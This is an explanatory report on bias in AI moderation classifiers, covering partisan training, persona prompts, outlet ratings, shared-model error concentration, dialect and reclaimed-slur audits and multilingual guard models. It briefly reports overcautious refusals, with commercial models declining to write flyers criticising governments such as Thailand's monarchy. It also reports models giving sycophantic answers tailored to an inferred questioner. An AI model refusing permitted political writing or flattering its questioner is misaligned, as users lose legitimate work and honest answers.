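In October 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them, as Wallace reports. That month, Brazil's electoral court required Meta to explain how its AI tool treated content about each candidate, after President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused the company of restricting his reach. Meta blamed technical errors and denied any unequal treatment. Electoral prosecutors replied that the errors had varied by candidate, and told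 the court that Meta had still not fully complied with its orders.

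## Controlled tests: do labels for news and politics inherit the base model's values?

Meta's switch from Gemini to Muse Spark raised the question of whether a classifier inherits values from its base model. Researchers can answer it by giving several models the same posts and instructions and comparing the labels. Meta's averages and X's code don't contain enough information to answer it.

The inheritance claim needs separate evidence for each of three steps: a base model absorbs attitudes from its training text, the attitudes survive fine-tuning or prompting, and they then alter the labels on actual posts.

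| Link | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training text to base model | Models that differ only in their training text give different answers to political questions |
| Base model to classifier | Classifiers with the same prompt or fine-tuning data, but different base models, label the same posts differently |
| Classifier to news and political posts | Errors fall unevenly across parties, topics or outlets, on posts whose correct label is known |

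A classifier that misses abuse aimed at conservatives leaves them less protected, while one that flags their acceptable posts restricts what they can say. The charge of gatekeeping mainly concerns the second error, which is harder to test because someone must first establish that the posts are acceptable.

### Training a model on partisan text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether political slant in a model's training text carries through to the classifiers built on it. The researchers started with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They trained one copy each on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums, after filtering out hateful passages. Then they fine-tuned the original and the four copies on identical examples, once to detect hate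 speech and once to detect false claims. The copies differed only in the extra text they were trained on, so only that text could explain a consistent difference in their results.

To check the first link, they used the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that gives an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and 10. A higher social score means more conservative answers. Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and longer training on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes.

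The table gives some of the results after fine-tuning, as percentages. Higher is better.

| Extra training text | Hate speech, overall | Against Black people | Against LGBTQ+ people | Against men | Against white people | False claims, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 88.75 | 89.93 | 90.19 | 85.63 | 86.22 | 88.61 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 89.84 | 89.96 | 86.20 | 85.13 | 87.84 |
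| Right-leaning news | 88.45 | 88.81 | 88.91 | 86.93 | 86.35 | 86.51 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 88.03 | 88.43 | 83.69 | 86.86 | 86.01 |

The four classifiers' overall scores for hate speech differ by less than half a point, so a company that checked only those scores would think the classifiers interchangeable. Their scores differ more by target. The left-trained copies did one to two points better on hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-trained copies did slightly better on hatred of white people. Feng and colleagues report the same pattern for hatred of men, but only the copy trained on right-leaning news fits it, and the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit had the lowest score of all.

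The results on false claims are closer to journalism. The left-trained copies were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN and the *New York Times*, and the right-trained copies did the reverse. For example, both right-trained copies accepted Donald Trump's false claim that crime was reaching record levels, while both left-trained copies accepted Bernie Sanders's false comparison of water rates in Flint, Michigan, and Burlington, Vermont. The original RoBERTa, before this added training, got both right.

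The experiment shows that partisan text can bias a classifier, and that fine-tuning on tens of thousands of labelled examples doesn't necessarily remove the bias. It doesn't show how biased commercial classifiers are, because Feng and colleagues chose their text for its slant, whereas commercial base models learn from a mixture whose political balance outsiders can't easily measure. Fine-tuning on 76,736 hate-speech examples left a slant in place, so the 13,997 examples that Inan and colleagues used for Llama Guard might remove even less, although the two models are too different for a firm prediction.

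### Comparing the labels of existing models

Later research has cast doubt on questionnaires as a measure of a model's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes an experiment on six models with 1,643 political and policy questions, including all 62 from the Political Compass Test. For 587 of the questions, the researchers also tried versions in which the person asking claimed to be, for example, a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. They conclude that such audits partly measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, because a model's answers depend on who it infers is asking. A model's quiz score is therefore weak evidence of how it would label posts. Although a classifier has no conversation partner, it might react in a similar way to the poster's biography, which is included in the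 sample prompt in Liu and colleagues' paper.

Comparing the labels themselves is safer. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most combined one of 125 groups with a hateful phrase, so the wording stayed the same while the target changed. The table gives the average scores of six systems for hateful sentences about two of the groups.

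| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation tool | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.417 | 0.814 |

Scores from different systems don't share a scale, and a platform could compensate for a low-scoring system by lowering its threshold. Comparing the two columns within a row avoids this problem. The tool from Mistral, a French AI company, scored attacks on the two groups almost equally, while OpenAI's scored attacks on Christians almost twice as high as attacks on "woke people". This difference isn't necessarily prejudice, because many platforms' rules protect religion but not political opinion, and a classifier built for such rules ought to treat the two differently.

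Mistral's results fit the idea that a moderation tool inherits its base model's values better than OpenAI's do. Mistral built its moderation tool on one of its smaller language models. The tool had the highest average score of the seven systems, 0.943, and the company's general-purpose model, Mistral Large, came second with 0.797. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that the tendency to give high scores may be inherent in Mistral's systems. But OpenAI's moderation tool scored attacks on Christians 0.226 higher than GPT-4o did, and attacks on "woke people" slightly lower. OpenAI doesn't disclose the tool's design, so it may have a different base model, or specialised training may have overridden the base model's tendencies.

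Fasching and Lelkes also tested acceptable sentences. According to their university's Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's tool treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Those two would probably rate a newspaper's court report that quotes a slur as more harmful than the others would. All seven systems are now old, and their successors may rate the same sentences differently.

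### How models rate news outlets

A platform can also judge a story by who published it. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three models rate 47 American and German outlets for credibility and bias, then compared the results with expert ratings and with surveys of people from different political camps. All three models agreed closely with the experts and less closely with the public. For the American outlets, every model's ratings were closer to the views of the centre-left than to those of other camps, while the German results were more mixed.

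The closeness to the American centre-left has at least two possible explanations. The models may lean that way, or centre-left Americans may agree with the experts more often than other Americans do, in which case any model that copied the experts would appear to lean left. To tell these apart, researchers would have to pick outlets where the experts and the centre-left disagree and see whose ratings the models match.

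Tests of older models found a clearer slant. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites a study by Yang and Menczer in which ChatGPT's credibility ratings correlated only moderately with experts' ratings (0.54, where 1 would mean an identical ranking).

 

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found this slant when it compared models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites against fixed criteria. Where the two differed, the models tended to call right-leaning outlets unreliable and centre or left-leaning ones reliable. Real differences in quality can't explain those errors unless NewsGuard is too generous to right-leaning outlets. The models also disagreed with each other. Of the outlets that another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, gave medium credibility, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 3.1 called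 66% unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more balanced. A platform that relied on such ratings could change how it rates many medium-credibility outlets just by switching models.

An outlet's rating is a crude label for a single story. A platform that used outlet ratings would demote an accurate council report if it came from a low-rated paper.

### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about those with restrictive laws. The requests came from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the person asking.

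Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, citing the country's law against insulting the monarchy. Some models declined to write flyers against leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote them against others such as Donald Trump.

If a base model has learned to associate criticism of the Thai king with danger, a classifier built on it might flag a news report about a Thai protest. The Board's results do not show whether this happens, because its researchers tested what models write, not how they label text. A model could refuse to write a satirical poem and still label the same poem acceptable. The effect also varied among writing tasks. When the researchers asked for opinions about governments, refusal rates did not differ significantly between permissive and restrictive countries. The Board could not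 identify the cause of the effect, but lists training data, later adjustments and deliberate restrictions as possibilities.

A direct test would be easy to run. A researcher could take one protest flyer, change only the country and the leader's name, and ask each model whether each version breaks a rule against incitement.

### Changing the instructions instead of the model

A platform can also introduce its own slant through the prompt. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, measured this with personas, short descriptions of a person whose viewpoint the model should adopt. They had six openly available models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people. For each model, they picked 100 personas from each corner of the compass and had the model moderate as each of them. Three text models judged 10,000 statements,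 and three models that also read images judged 458 memes.

Adding a persona barely changed the text models' average accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one. Civelli and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as negligible across all models, but one small image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

The balance between false positives and misses did change. The table converts the published rates for Llama-3.1-70B into approximate counts per 10,000 statements.

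| Personas | Statements flagged | Wrongly flagged | Violations missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 3,670 | 1,850 | 360 | 77.9% |
| Authoritarian right | 3,150 | 1,540 | 570 | 78.9% |

Switching from the right-wing personas to the left-wing ones adds about 310 wrong flags and prevents about 210 misses, while accuracy changes by one point. This is much like lowering the threshold for flagging content, which a platform might do for reasons unrelated to politics.

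A further test, on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, gave a more partisan result. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 69.6% of the attacks on liberals when given left-wing personas and 51.0% when given right-wing ones. For attacks on Republicans, it flagged 55.5% with left-wing personas and 68.0% with right-wing ones. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did not show this partisan pattern. With a left-wing persona, it flagged more attacks on every group. All 688 posts were abusive, so the test measured protection from abuse, not whether a right-wing persona would make a model flag more of liberals' acceptable posts.

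Civelli and colleagues instructed each model to be partisan, so their experiment is better evidence about prompts than about biases embedded in the models. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), which publicised the study, links the findings to embedded biases. A platform is unlikely to tell its classifier to think like a partisan, but its prompt might well begin by telling the model that it is a strict safety expert.

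In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), personas based on Myers-Briggs personality types, which have no political content, also changed the hate-speech labels of four models. Part of the effect Civelli and colleagues measured may therefore come from changing the prompt at all, rather than from the persona's politics. But this can't easily explain why the larger models protected their own persona's side, because random changes in the labels would not depend on the target's politics.

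### Telling inherited bias from added bias

Labelled data can add a bias that the base model never had. Bernard describes classifiers at Sony PlayStation that flagged positive remarks about minority groups. The classifiers had learned from the platform's past moderation records, where those groups appeared mostly in discriminatory posts. Sony used language models to generate more balanced training examples, and false positives fell without a matching rise in false negatives.

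Fine-tuning on human labels can also make a classifier's judgements less like its base model's and more like the annotators'. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and several language models detect political slant in news articles, and found systematic differences. A fine-tuned RoBERTa came closest to the human labels.

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) studied how safety alignment, the training that teaches a model to avoid harmful output, affects hate-speech detection. They concluded that the differences between models are better described in terms of "censorship-as-deployed" than safety alignment alone. This is a reason to test the finished system as well as its base model.

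Another approach is to train a model to depend less on its own assumptions. Bernard reports that Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, and Samidh Chakrabarti trained a small model named COPE on several different policies and the verdicts each one leads to. A model trained this way can't rely on a fixed idea of what is harmful, because the right answer depends on the policy. Willner says COPE is less influenced by prior conceptions than the leading general models. He co-founded a company that supplies such systems, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

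A platform could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose its classifier flags acceptable posts from one party's supporters more often than those from the other's. The platform could test two base models, each with two versions of the policy, and measure the gap between the parties' false-positive rates in percentage points.

| | Policy bans "inflammatory" posts | Policy bans threats and slurs |
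|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 6 | 2 |
| Base model B | 5 | 1 |

In this hypothetical example, rewriting the policy narrows the gap by four points and changing the model narrows it by one, so most of the bias comes from the policy. With different numbers, the model's supplier could be mostly to blame. Outsiders can't run this test on X's system, because X withholds its main prompts.

### Several platforms, one model

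A biased or mistaken label does more harm if other platforms repeat it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which uses hiring as its example, shows that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their choices can be worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate on each individual case. This is because every employer may overlook a good candidate whom the algorithm underrates.

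Suppose three platforms each wrongly flag 2% of acceptable posts, and the same million acceptable posts appear on all three. If the errors are independent, all three platforms will flag about 8 of those posts (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 1,000,000). If the platforms use one model with the same instructions and threshold, all three will flag about 20,000.

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
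| Wrong flags in total | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Posts flagged on at least one platform | 58,808 | 20,000 |
| Posts flagged on all three | 8 | 20,000 |

The shared model makes no more wrong flags than the separate ones, but it concentrates them on fewer posts. More authors therefore avoid wrong flags entirely, while those who are wrongly flagged have nowhere else to post.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this concentration outcome homogenization and measure it by dividing the observed rate of failure everywhere by the rate expected if errors were independent. In the example, that is 0.02 divided by 0.000008, or 2,500. Real cases probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Even if only a tenth of each platform's errors came from a common source, about 2,000 posts in a million would fail on all three platforms, 250 times as many as with independent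 errors.

Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data generally made outcomes more homogeneous, while sharing a base model had mixed effects. With text, outcomes were most homogeneous when the researchers left the base model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, and less so when they fine-tuned the base model. With images, models trained from scratch on the same data were more homogeneous than models built on a shared base. The text experiments compared different tasks, such as judging film reviews and detecting hate speech, so they can't show how often two platforms would flag the same post.

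Models with no known common supplier can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often gave the same wrong answer to test questions, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a connection between the models. In moderation with only two possible labels, two models that are both wrong always agree, so it would be more useful to measure how often they are wrong about the same post.

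Other researchers think the danger of monoculture is overstated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can match or beat a diverse market if it combines several algorithms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the overall loss in one model of hiring and finds no grave risk there. Feng and colleagues' results support combining models. Their partisan classifiers scored 90.21 on hate speech when combined, while the best single one scored 88.78.

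These arguments concern average quality. A combined model may wrongly flag fewer posts, but each mistake is repeated on every platform that uses the model. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one gatekeeper is not usually a moral problem in itself, but becomes one when the same decision shuts a person out of many opportunities at once.

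### Equally accurate models that disagree

The opposite worry is that how a post is treated depends on which of several similarly accurate models a platform uses. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. For 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 gave different labels.

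That figure includes texts on which only one version differed from the rest, so it would tend to rise with more versions. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts, which is a better guide to what might happen if a platform retrained its classifier. Researchers had designed many of the texts to be difficult, but the versions sometimes disagreed even on texts where human annotators were unanimous.

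Inherited bias can't explain these disagreements, because all the versions had the same base model and training data. The disagreements also show that the base model doesn't fully determine a classifier's labels, so two platforms that fine-tune the same model separately may label the same post differently.

Gomez and colleagues compare such a classifier to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that it violates the principle that only clear rules may restrict speech. The comparison doesn't quite fit a classifier that always gives the same post the same verdict, because the company makes the arbitrary choice only once, when it picks a version. But the person who wrote the post can't know that an equally accurate version would have allowed it.

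Which worry applies depends on how platforms obtain their classifiers. If each platform fine-tunes its own, their errors will differ more, so an author whose post is rejected by one platform has a better chance on another, and a second classifier is a useful check on appeal. If platforms buy the same finished model and give it similar instructions, they will tend to make the same errors. Letting several versions of a model vote makes the verdict less random, but platforms that use the same panel will still share its mistakes.

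The two problems can also occur together. A supplier might pick one of many equally accurate versions more or less by chance and sell it to every platform, so the council report could fail on all of them because of a random seed.

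## Controlled tests: dialects, minority languages and reclaimed words

Errors tied to a dialect or a language affect the same people every time they post, whereas errors that come from a random seed affect authors more or less by chance.

### African American English in 2019

Much of the early evidence concerned African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans use. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and its AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

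To find the cause, Sap and colleagues examined two collections of labelled tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. In both, crowdworkers had marked tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive far more often than other tweets. The researchers trained a classifier on each collection and counted how many acceptable tweets it flagged.

| Training collection | Label | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | White-aligned tweets wrongly flagged |
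|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), so a company that checked only accuracy would have concluded that AAE speakers got the better service. Accuracy was probably higher because annotators had marked most of the AAE tweets in that collection as offensive, and a classifier that tends to label AAE as offensive will usually match their labels. The table may understate the problem, because it counts tweets as acceptable only if the annotators had not marked them as offensive.

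Those annotators saw each tweet as bare text, with no information about who had written it or to whom. Sap and colleagues tested whether this mattered by showing 1,351 tweets to new groups of crowdworkers. Without extra information, workers judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings of AAE tweets. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers identified the dialect in the instructions, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. A sentence of context changed many labels, though some workers may only have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced.

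In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar pattern in five datasets, using simple classifiers that count words and short phrases. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave a negative label such as "hate" or "abusive" more often to tweets in AAE, in one case 2.7 times as often. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same commonly misjudged word, the gap usually shrank but didn't close. Particular words therefore explain part of the bias, and other features of the dialect seem to explain the rest.

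Like Sony's classifiers, these classifiers treated certain words as signs of harm because of the examples chosen for training. Researchers often gathered tweets by searching for slurs, and annotators without context then marked many of the friendly uses as offensive. Training data still has this problem. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) merged ten datasets to fine-tune a moderation model from Microsoft's Phi-4. One dataset consists of Reddit comments containing slurs, and the merged version labels 98.2% of them unsafe. The unsafe class includes non-derogatory uses and even words with an innocent second meaning.

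Today's language models were trained on far more AAE than the 2019 classifiers were, but they still tend to correct it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models it tested were more likely to continue an AAE text in standard English than in AAE. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences when the text was in AAE. Both findings concern how models write and learn, so they are only indirect evidence of how a classifier built on such a model would label a post.

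Dialect bias is also easy to overestimate. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined AAE tweets that crowdworkers had "translated" into standard English to test for such bias. In over 10% of pairs, the AAE version contained more swear words. A classifier that flagged the AAE tweets more often might be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

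### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Some communities have reclaimed slurs once aimed at them and use the words among themselves with pride or affection. A classifier that judges posts by their vocabulary will flag these uses along with attacks. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counterspeech, but missed hate expressed in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the other three.

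Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, examined whether language models are ready to replace Perspective API for this kind of speech. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the anti-gay slur). The posts came from a collection that Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had built for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* with annotators from the communities concerned. At least five annotators judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the community. The majority judgment was used as the reference label, which classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

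The audit tested four moderation systems alongside four general-purpose models. Some of the moderation systems can't output "reclaimed" or "derogatory" as labels, so Chance and Chang converted those systems' usual output into these labels.

| Moderation system | General-purpose partner | Output counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | GPT-4o | A direct answer |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Llama 3.1 8B | "Unsafe" |
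| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2 9B | A score above 0.5 for breaking a hate-speech policy |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | WildLlama 7B | "Harmful request" |

For Perspective API, the baseline, they used a threshold of 0.7 on its score for attacks on identity.

Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

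A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random guessing. Suppose a model labels 59% of posts as reclaimed, the same share as the annotators. Random guesses at that rate would match the annotators on about 52% of posts. To reach a kappa of 0.30, the model would have to match them on about 66%.

Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the b-word, which is widely used casually outside the community that reclaimed it. It was lowest on the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, after Chance and Chang gave them a more detailed prompt.

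WildGuard flagged every post with a reclaimed word as a harmful request. This shows what could happen if a platform ran such a model on ordinary posts without adapting it. It doesn't show that WildGuard fails at its own job, because its designers built it to screen what people ask chatbots to do, and a tweet isn't a request.

Llama Guard 3 is a better test of whether a guard model follows its own policy. That policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. A friendly use of a reclaimed word does neither, yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, almost always under "hate", the same category it gave to the attacks. OpenAI's scores erred in both directions, with raised hate or harassment scores for many reclaimed posts and near-zero hate scores for many derogatory uses of the b-word.

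Purpose-built moderation systems were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 were effectively tied, and GPT-4o was slightly ahead of Omni-Moderation. Comparing WildGuard with WildLlama reveals little about the effect of fine-tuning, because Machlovi and colleagues describe WildGuard as a version of Mistral-7B. If so, WildLlama is not its base model. On the f-word, agreement was above zero for some model families and below zero for others, which may be a sign that guard models inherit something from their base models.

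### What a better-worded policy changed

With policy-as-prompt, one simple possible remedy is to tell the model that reclaimed words are acceptable. Chance and Chang tried this by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and fell for Llama 3 and WildLlama. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had no adjustable prompt in this set-up.

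ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Most of the gain came from the model becoming more lenient. Its violation scores fell by an average of 0.13 on reclaimed posts and 0.06 on derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this drop uniform. That description fits the n-word best, where scores fell by 0.15 on reclaimed posts and 0.13 on derogatory ones. On the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones.

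A platform could have achieved something similar by raising its threshold, which would likewise have let through more abuse. F1 obscures this increase in missed abuse. A system that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have an F1 of 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's, but would catch no attacks.

The new prompts also led the models to repeat terms from the definitions in their explanations, where they had previously cited features of the post, such as emojis or hashtags. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A user who received such an explanation might think the model had compared their post with the policy, when it had perhaps only repeated the policy's wording.

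The audit has several limits besides the converted outputs. It covers only three slurs in one language, and all the models are at least about two years old, so current ones may do better. With 100 posts per slur, sampling error could move a kappa by about 0.2 in either direction, so a slightly negative kappa can't be told apart from zero.

The annotators also disagreed a great deal with each other. In *IYKYK*, Chance and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, and the models' results ranked the three words in the same order. Some of the systems' apparent weakness on the n-word may therefore reflect uncertain reference labels. The 21 annotators were recruited through groups for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and other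 members of those communities might have judged the posts differently. The evidence that these systems flag a lot of friendly speech is stronger than the evidence that they treat Black speakers worst.

Much of the disagreement is about context missing from the text, such as who wrote it. For posts containing the n-word or the f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to annotators' judgements when the annotators imagined that the writer was outside the group the slur targets. A platform could supply some of this context by showing the model the author's biography, as Meta's sample prompt does, but people's freedom to use a word would then depend on the model's prediction of their race or sexuality.

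### Errors in other languages

Speakers of less-studied languages face false positives too, but the greater danger is often that abuse against them goes undetected. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two of the gravest cases. In 2018, an assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International later reported that Meta's systems failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia. A classifier that never flags anything in a language produces no false positives, but it also does nothing to protect that language's speakers from abuse.

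Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems in eleven languages, on sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech. Some, for example, quoted it to condemn it, and others only named a group. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. The table gives results for an older type of toxicity classifier and two guard models: the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and PolyGuard, which its developers trained on 17 languages.

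| Language | Older classifier: harmless flagged | Older classifier: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8% | 42.1% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 55.7% | 29.3% | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 40.7% | 45.7% | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 43.9% | 51.7% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
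| Hindi in Latin script | 57.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Newer models are often much better. In eight of the eleven languages, Qwen3Guard missed fewer harmful sentences and flagged fewer harmless ones than the older classifier. PolyGuard missed very little outside Arabic and Hindi but flagged more than half of the harmless sentences in every language.

Because each system has its own threshold, Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often it gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The older classifier scored between 0.52 and 0.64. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard both averaged 0.81 in nine languages, but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. A much smaller version of Qwen3Guard scored almost the same as the large one in Arabic and Hindi, so the extra capability had helped mainly in languages where the small model already did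 better. Native speakers did far better than the models in both Arabic and Hindi, so the sentences were possible to judge.

Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language tested, but it also missed more than three-quarters of the Hindi hate speech. Looking only at false positives would make it seem that Hindi speakers got the best treatment. The error figure that Meta publishes, wrongful removals, could mislead in the same way if Meta broke it down by language without also reporting the abuse it missed.

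Sabadin and colleagues argue that PolyGuard both silences Arabic speakers and fails to protect them. The claim that it fails to protect them is well supported, but the claim that it silences them is weaker, because by their own test the differences between languages in PolyGuard's false positives were no larger than chance would produce. They warn that rankings of languages are unreliable in general. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10% and each was tested on 100 sentences, the measured rates of the best and worst would still differ by about nine percentage points on average.

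The test sentences were deliberately difficult, so error rates should be lower on a live platform. Guard models like these are also designed for chatbot requests, not social posts. All three authors run or advise a company that detects harm from behaviour instead of vocabulary, the approach their paper recommends. None of the eleven languages is truly short of data, though, and results may be worse in languages that are. According to Sabadin and colleagues, *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog, and AfriHate, which covers fifteen African languages, found that performance depended heavily on the language.

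Unlike PolyGuard, some guard models flag very little. Figures in *SingGuard* (2026) imply that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only about 2% of acceptable prompts in one multilingual test set and 4% in another. It missed 42% of the harmful prompts in the first and 71% in the second.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, found a similar trade-off in 13 language settings. They took rules from AI regulations and official guidance, then generated chatbot requests that broke or respected those rules. They phrased some requests plainly and hid the purpose of others in professional or bureaucratic language.

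| Guard model | Plain: harmful caught | Plain: acceptable flagged | Disguised: harmful caught | Disguised: acceptable flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's model for written policies, because it received the relevant rule with each request and the other three did not. The main practical lesson is that a model that accepts a local rule as input doesn't depend on a list of harms its developers drew up in advance. In this test, however, gpt-oss-safeguard also flagged more than a quarter of the acceptable plain requests. The figures combine all the languages. Five language models supplied the reference labels, and human annotators agreed with them 81.6% of the time.

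### Why the errors arise

The simplest cause is a shortage of training examples. Without enough examples of abuse and ordinary conversation in a language, a model can't learn to recognise the forms abuse takes or identify what is harmless. Shortage doesn't explain everything, though, because PolyGuard's training languages include Arabic and Hindi, the two languages on which it performed worst in Sabadin and colleagues' test.

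Developers often fill the gaps by machine-translating English examples, and Sabadin and colleagues say that recent guard models rely substantially on this method. Translation can supply foreign versions of English insults, but not the insults that exist only in the other language. For example, an English dataset would contain nothing that translates into *upojati* (literally "sub-nation"), a common Bengali term for Indigenous people in Bangladesh, who object to it.

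Tests can have the same gap. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes good multilingual benchmarks as scarce and creates its own by machine translation. A model trained on translated text may do well on a translated test but fail on what people actually write. PolyGuard's F1 was 0.89 for prompts in its developers' own benchmark and 0.71 for plain requests in *BabelSafe*, which uses no translation, though the benchmarks' different rules probably account for some of the drop.

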